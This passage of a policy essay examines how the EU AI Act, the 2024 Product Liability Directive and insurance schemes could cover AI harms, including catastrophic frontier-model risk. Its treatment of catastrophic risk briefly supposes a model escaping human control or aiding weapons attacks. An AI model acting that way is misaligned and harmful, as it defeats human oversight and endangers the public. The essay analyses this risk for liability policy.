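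That leaves the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and the new Product Liability Directive of the same year. The AI Act sets safety duties but contains very little on compensation. The directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* confirms that products now include software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Chambers' *How will the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 impact businesses?* adds that the 1985 rules continue to apply to products on the market before that date, so both regimes will apply for years. National law still governs claims based on fault, such as a guest's claim against a careless restaurant.

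Li and Faure (2025), in *The insurability of AI-related risks*, ask whether the new European rules make AI easier to insure. They conclude that the rules can help insurers assess risks but may also make losses harder to foresee, by adding uncertainty about law and causation and creating adverse selection and moral hazard. According to a summary in the *Special issue on Legal & Economic Issues of Digital Technologies in Insurance* (2025) from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, they are also concerned about potential large-scale losses.

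Faure's conditions of insurability, applied to the main provisions, suggest the following effects.

| Provision | Helps the insurer | Makes the risk harder to price |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: technical documentation and conformity assessment | Gives evidence about a system's safety before the insurer sets a price | Shows compliance, which is not the same as a low risk |
| AI Act: monitoring after sale | Builds up the loss data that insurers lack | Takes years to produce useful statistics |
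| Directive: software counts as a product | Settles an old dispute about whether strict liability applies | Exposes more developers to claims |
| Directive: disclosure of evidence and easier proof | Lets insurers learn from the evidence in earlier cases | Makes the outcome of a claim less certain |
| Directive: psychological harm and loss of data | Names the kinds of harm that count | Adds losses with little claims history |

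The directive is milder on causation than Faure and Li feared. The victim still bears the burden of proof, but if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The producer may rebut the presumption. The directive also keeps the development risk defence, though member states may depart from it. However, it no longer lets member states cap a producer's total liability for identical defective products, as the 1985 directive did. This fits Faure's objection to caps, but it removes a limit on what insurers might have to pay.

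The help from the AI Act may also come late. The Act applies in stages, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems.

Li and Faure did not regret the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. In *Does the EU Need an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive?* (2025), they argue that the economic case for European liability rules on AI is weak and that national rules may better suit local preferences. This is hard to reconcile with their concern for legal certainty, since an insurer operating across the EU then has to predict how the courts of 27 countries will rule. Yet Insurance Europe, the industry's European federation, called for the proposal's withdrawal in its *Updated key messages on AILD* on the ground that it would create legal uncertainty. Insurers also had a financial interest in the withdrawal, because easier claims would have cost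 them money under policies they had already sold. Andrea Bertolini reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study for the Parliament. According to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, he found the existing rules, including the new directive, inadequate for AI.

### Have insurers been reluctant?

In 2025 most cover for AI was still unintended. Lior and Madhok (2025), in *Insuring the AI age*, call it "silent AI" cover, meaning that an ordinary liability or cyber policy may pay for an AI accident because its wording does not exclude one. If the restaurant had a general liability policy, that policy might well have compensated the burned guest.

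Insurers have since begun to limit this cover, at least in the United States. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites figures from The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, so the figure does not show how many policies contain one.

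For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who decide on corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. About nine in ten were interested in insurance for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but that does not mean their firms would pay what an insurer would charge. The survey also found signs of adverse selection.

The same study scored generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. By CSIS's account, generative AI failed three and had difficulty meeting five more. The most basic problem, according to CSIS, is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist. The reason Faure and Li gave in 2022 was similar.

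Some insurers nevertheless sell dedicated policies. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, describes one from HSB, an American insurer, and lists the accidents HSB has in mind, such as a slip caused by an AI-run ventilation system, or water damage after a chatbot writes faulty installation instructions. These are familiar, modest losses, and HSB can estimate their cost even if it does not know how often AI will cause them.

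QBE, another insurer, covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the customer can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules. This condition supports Li and Faure's view that regulation can help insurers tell good risks from bad ones. But a company that expects its insurer to pay its fines has less reason to fear the regulator.

So insurers are reluctant, as Faure and Li predicted, but they have not generally refused to cover AI. The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears of uninsurability are exaggerated. The new policies support their view for ordinary accidents. Exclusions don't necessarily contradict it, since an insurer may remove AI from a general policy to sell the cover separately at its own price. Lior and Madhok point out that cyber risks also began as silent cover before insurers developed dedicated policies. This evidence doesn't show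 whether insurers could bear a catastrophic loss, since the accidents HSB describes are small and mostly independent.

### Should insurability shape liability?

Governments often hesitate to impose a liability that nobody will insure. Faure and Li understand the politics but treat the choice of liability rule and its insurability as separate questions, because liability rules and financial security have different goals. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) address the choice of rule in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*. They argue that because people still have some control over AI systems, the law should give those people reasons to prevent harm. A business using AI should face liability that reflects how much control it has, which will vary by sector.

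Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, wants lawmakers to consider insurance when they choose a liability rule. In The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, he argues that broad strict liability for businesses would make people pay twice for much of the same protection. Suppose an accident costs a victim 10,000 euros, of which her health insurance pays 8,000. If the producer also insures the full 10,000 and adds the premium to its price, customers pay for 18,000 euros of cover against a loss of 10,000. They still gain if strict liability prevents enough accidents, but otherwise it hurts the people it was meant to protect.

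The size of this effect depends on the country. Where a health insurer can recover its costs from the liable party, the premiums it charges should fall, and most of the remaining double cost is the expense of recovering the money.

Faure and Li do not entirely separate the two questions. They oppose reversing the burden of proof on causation partly because it could make AI uninsurable, and Faure has long favoured proportional liability partly because it is easier to insure. Their separation makes more sense as a warning against limiting liability to what insurers can currently cover. Governments did this with nuclear power, and the caps stayed in place long after the industry had matured.

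## Can catastrophic risk from advanced AI be insured?

Faure and Li have written about restaurant robots, recruitment software and self-driving cars, but apparently not about an AI system that causes a catastrophe. They come closest in their 2025 article, with a concern about large-scale losses.

Other writers have asked whether anyone could insure the harm from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time). Such a model might shut down a power grid in a cyberattack, help someone build a biological weapon, or escape human control. Several of these writers borrow from the nuclear liability rules that Faure criticised, so his conditions and objections are directly relevant to their proposals. But applying them to advanced AI is an inference from his work, and he may not share the conclusions.

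### Faure's conditions and frontier models

An insurer has no statistics to work from, because no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, and any data would go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and many of his co-authors work for insurers or brokers.) An insurer would therefore have to model how an accident might happen, as nuclear insurers do.

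Experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. Lawfare, a website on law and security, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, whose median estimate of the probability that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%. One in ten said 25% or more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk between 10% and 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%.

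Nobody can insure against extinction, but experts may well disagree as much about the probability of smaller disasters as they do about that of extinction. If a $20 billion accident has a 5% probability over 50 years, its yearly probability is about 0.1% and the fair annual premium is about $20 million. At 50% over the same period, the yearly probability is about 1.4% and the fair annual premium is about $275 million.

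A range this wide doesn't rule out insurance. Estimates of the probability of a nuclear meltdown differ by even more, and insurers still cover reactors up to a fixed limit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares how insurers have priced cyber, nuclear, terrorism and pandemic risks. He concludes that they do fairly well with dangers they have thought about, even when data are scarce, but badly with dangers they never considered, such as terrorism before 2001 or the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. An insurer can at least list feared AI disasters, but it can't know which ones it has missed.

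The possible size of the loss is a harder problem. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. He thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could pay that much themselves, but that it would probably bankrupt smaller AI start-ups. In 2025 he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have grown a great deal since.

A much larger catastrophe would make almost any developer judgment proof. If a developer with $100 billion in assets caused $1 trillion of harm, it could lose only a tenth of what its victims lost.

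AI developers have trouble getting insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies cannot buy as much insurance as they would like, and that some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave many of the feared disasters uninsured.

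Correlated losses are mainly a problem for insurers of the businesses that use AI. An insurer might cover 1,000 firms that each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will rarely have more than 20 claims a year. If all the firms rely on one model, and it fails either for all of them or for none, the insurer will have no claims in most years but 1,000 claims, worth $10 billion, in about one year in a hundred.

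Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They regard concentration among providers as the only threat that poses a new problem for insurance theory. The losses are not independent, their total has no clear maximum, and no buyer would pay a premium that covered the worst case. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such a loss across many policyholders, though they relied on public materials and did not examine the policies.

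A hurricane also causes correlated losses, but insurers can measure its strength and see where it struck. They have no comparable scale for a faulty model, which can affect customers anywhere. Leung and colleagues suggest that firms keep a second provider ready, which helps only if the firms can switch to it.

Insurers would also struggle to judge how careful a developer is, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safer AI company from a more dangerous one. Trout replies that an insurer could still base premiums on the scale of a developer's business and refuse cover to developers that lack certain safeguards. Charging by scale would discourage reckless expansion, but it would do little to reward developers for taking care.

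### Copying the nuclear cap

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed treating AI developers much as nuclear law treats reactor operators. A developer would be strictly liable for any event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, which would have to carry insurance. The law would cap its liability well above what it could pay from its own assets. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably not make developers more careful.

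Faure's main objection to nuclear liability caps also applies to advanced AI. If a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. With a cap of $200 billion, the developer's expected liability is only $200 million a year, and the other $800 million is a subsidy.

Trout responds that a developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so with a high liability cap and compulsory insurance it would pay more than it does now. That is true of a start-up, but the largest technology companies have market values in the trillions of dollars, so the cap could protect them from claims above it that they could partly pay.

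Trout also argues that a higher cap would reduce how much AI developers build without making them more careful. Faure would be unlikely to accept this as a defence, because he thinks capped liability makes nuclear electricity too cheap. If bearing the full cost would lead a developer to train fewer dangerous models, liability would be serving one of its purposes. Trout argues more persuasively that AI may bring large benefits that developers cannot charge for. But a government could subsidise useful applications directly instead of limiting liability.

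The cap would not solve the insurance problem either. Trout says premiums would be prohibitive without one, but the $200 billion cap is ten times the most insurance he later thought any company could buy. A government could instead limit the insurance it requires and leave liability uncapped, as Germany did for nuclear reactors.

Faure objects that channelling liability to one party removes the incentive to reduce the risk from everyone else who affects it. If only the developer were liable, a power company that handed control of its grid to an untested model would owe the victims nothing. Trout considers the developer best placed to prevent the harm, and more so as models become more autonomous. Trout and colleagues describe a milder version in which victims can sue only the developer, but the developer may recover money from others who contributed to the harm. This would preserve some of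 the power company's incentive to be careful, if the developer can prove what the company did.

### A pool of eight developers

Retrospective premiums look attractive for AI because the members of a pool don't need to know the probability of an accident, but the pool does need enough members to pay for one. If eight AI developers had to split equally the $6.7 billion that American reactors would have shared under the 2008 rules, each would owe about $840 million. No such pool exists, and the number eight is arbitrary.

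| Sharing $6.7 billion | 104 reactors | 8 AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each | $64.4 million | $837.5 million |
| Share of the loss | About 1% | 12.5% |
| Time needed at $15 million a year | Just over 4 years | About 56 years |
| Extra cost to each of the others if one cannot pay | About $0.6 million | About $120 million |

The largest technology companies could easily pay $838 million, but many start-ups could not. The pool could set contributions by revenue or computing power, though the richest members would then pay most of the total. If eight members shared the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe equally, each would pay $12.5 billion.

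The bill might also arrive when a developer is least able to pay it. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, expect a severe AI accident to push down the share prices of AI companies. A developer that depends on investors would then have to raise money while investors were withdrawing.

Because each developer would bear an eighth of any loss, it would have more reason to monitor the others than a reactor owner has to monitor its peers. The nuclear industry shows that such monitoring can work. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American plants, and Trout recounts that the institute once took ignored warnings to a company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's top managers. But AI developers compete fiercely, and none would want a rival inspecting its unreleased models, so the pool would probably need its own inspectors. It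 would also need to be compulsory, or the developers that thought themselves safest might leave.

### A specialised insurer

In his 2025 article, Trout recommends an insurer that covers only catastrophic AI risk. A few frontier developers would each have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for weapons or critical infrastructure. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

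He therefore proposes that the government encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, it could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly. Trout expects a mutual to invest more in safety, because its members would benefit from lower losses and could lend it their engineers.

Faure would probably support only part of this plan. His insolvency test would require only some developers to buy cover, since a $2 billion claim might bankrupt a start-up but not Alphabet. Trout wants Alphabet to insure as well, because he thinks competition and overconfidence lead developers to take too little care. His argument resembles the one from ignorance of risk, which Faure considers a weaker reason than insolvency to make insurance compulsory.

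The two also disagree about self-insurance. Faure would let a rich company rely on its own reserves if an authority checked them. Trout would forbid developers to use captives, arguing that a captive does little or nothing to correct its owner's judgment. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes the related argument that compulsory insurance is better than letting developers choose their own auditors, because an insurer risks its own capital on its assessment of the risk.

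However, a single compulsory insurer would have the power that worries Faure most, because a developer it rejected could not operate. If the insurer were a mutual, established developers could use it to keep out new competitors. With a policy limit of $2 billion, the insurer would want to prevent accidents, but it would have no financial reason to care whether an accident cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

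### The state as reinsurer

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions. Above that, they expect governments to provide most of the money. Such a limit on private cover would count as market failure, the first of the five conditions that Bruggeman, Faure and Fiore set for state reinsurance, though Faure would not accept that the limit exists on insurers' word alone.

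Risk-based premiums are the hardest condition to meet. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the American government charged reactor operators for its nuclear indemnity at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee.

He proposes that AI developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honesty. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a bonus if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% say that the risk of some disaster exceeds 1%, but the experts predicted 20% on average, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly as long as enough of the others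 do the same.

Developers would also take part, although they could save money by understating the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

This method can show what experts believe, but those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose private insurers cover the first $20 billion of a $500 billion catastrophe and the state covers the rest. With the yearly probabilities used earlier, the fair premium for the state's share could range from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. The fee would depend on how much computing power a developer uses, so unless the experts judged each developer separately, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount.

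Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary results from classified tests of frontier models, for example on whether a model could help build weapons. Insurers can't run such tests themselves, so the results would help them set prices. But insurers couldn't learn from the results how often a dangerous ability leads to a disaster.

Charging AI developers even a rough premium may be better than charging them nothing. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly promise to withhold help from disaster victims or a vital industry, so developers already have some public protection without paying for it.

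Whether state cover meets the remaining conditions depends on its design. It would leave room for private solutions if it started only above a large private layer. Freedom of choice matters little where nobody else sells the cover, though Trout's compulsory scheme would remove it. Trout wants the scheme to expire or to shift more of the risk to developers over time, but Congress has repeatedly extended the terrorism insurance scheme.

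CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop on the Price-Anderson model and introduce it in stages. Lawmakers would have to define what it covers, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A nuclear accident has an obvious location and operator, but after a cyberattack it may take years to establish whether an AI system made a difference.

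### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers lack. A catastrophe bond is a loan that investors partly or wholly lose if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil propose such bonds for AI. (Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk.) Investors would pay money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If the disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage. Because it would already be set aside, it would be available to victims even if the developer were insolvent.

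This protection would be expensive. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money each year and would demand four to six times that amount on top. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the cover per year, or five to seven times the fair premium. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which is still small compared with the losses at issue.

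Catastrophe bonds for AI would cost safer developers less, based on an independent index of safety practices. Nobody has built this index yet, and whoever does would have the same trouble as an insurer in observing how careful developers are. Investors may also dislike a bond that loses money when their technology shares are falling.

The contract must also specify what triggers a payment. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an outage at an AI provider, allows quick payment, but Leung and colleagues warn that the payment may not match the actual losses. They expect catastrophe bonds to arrive after mutuals and reinsurance pools but before a state backstop.

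Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. It might also mean that investors disliked the uncertainty, distrusted the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

### Charging for near misses

Some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages after smaller accidents instead. A court awards these damages on top of compensation. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends expanding them to address "catastrophic, uninsurable risks". It also recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses.

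Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a minor accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million. If a court adds $100 million in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happens, the developer's expected payment also rises by $1 million. The developer then has a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though it could never pay for one.

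Trout has four objections to punitive damages of this kind. They would be new and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Minor accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to find. Courts would have to guess at tiny probabilities. And developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety.

The third objection also applies to Trout's own scheme, although surveyed experts would probably guess better than a jury. The second is more damaging to Weil's idea, because a catastrophe without an earlier warning accident would never lead to a payment. A fee for each training run does not depend on an accident happening first. But a court can examine what a particular developer did wrong, and a fee based on computing power does not account for that.

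### When nobody is left to pay

Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so a larger pool or a higher liability limit would make no difference. Trout notes that governments, too, would be judgment proof in this case.

Payments made in advance could still reduce the danger. Trout would spend the revenue from his training fee on safety research, adding public money to projects that several developers choose to fund. He also expects that preventing smaller catastrophes will help prevent extinction, to the extent that they share causes. But the fee would then be a tax on dangerous activity, not insurance, and a developer that underestimated the danger might pay it and continue. A government that considers the risk too high has to set safety requirements and forbid the training or release of models that fail them.
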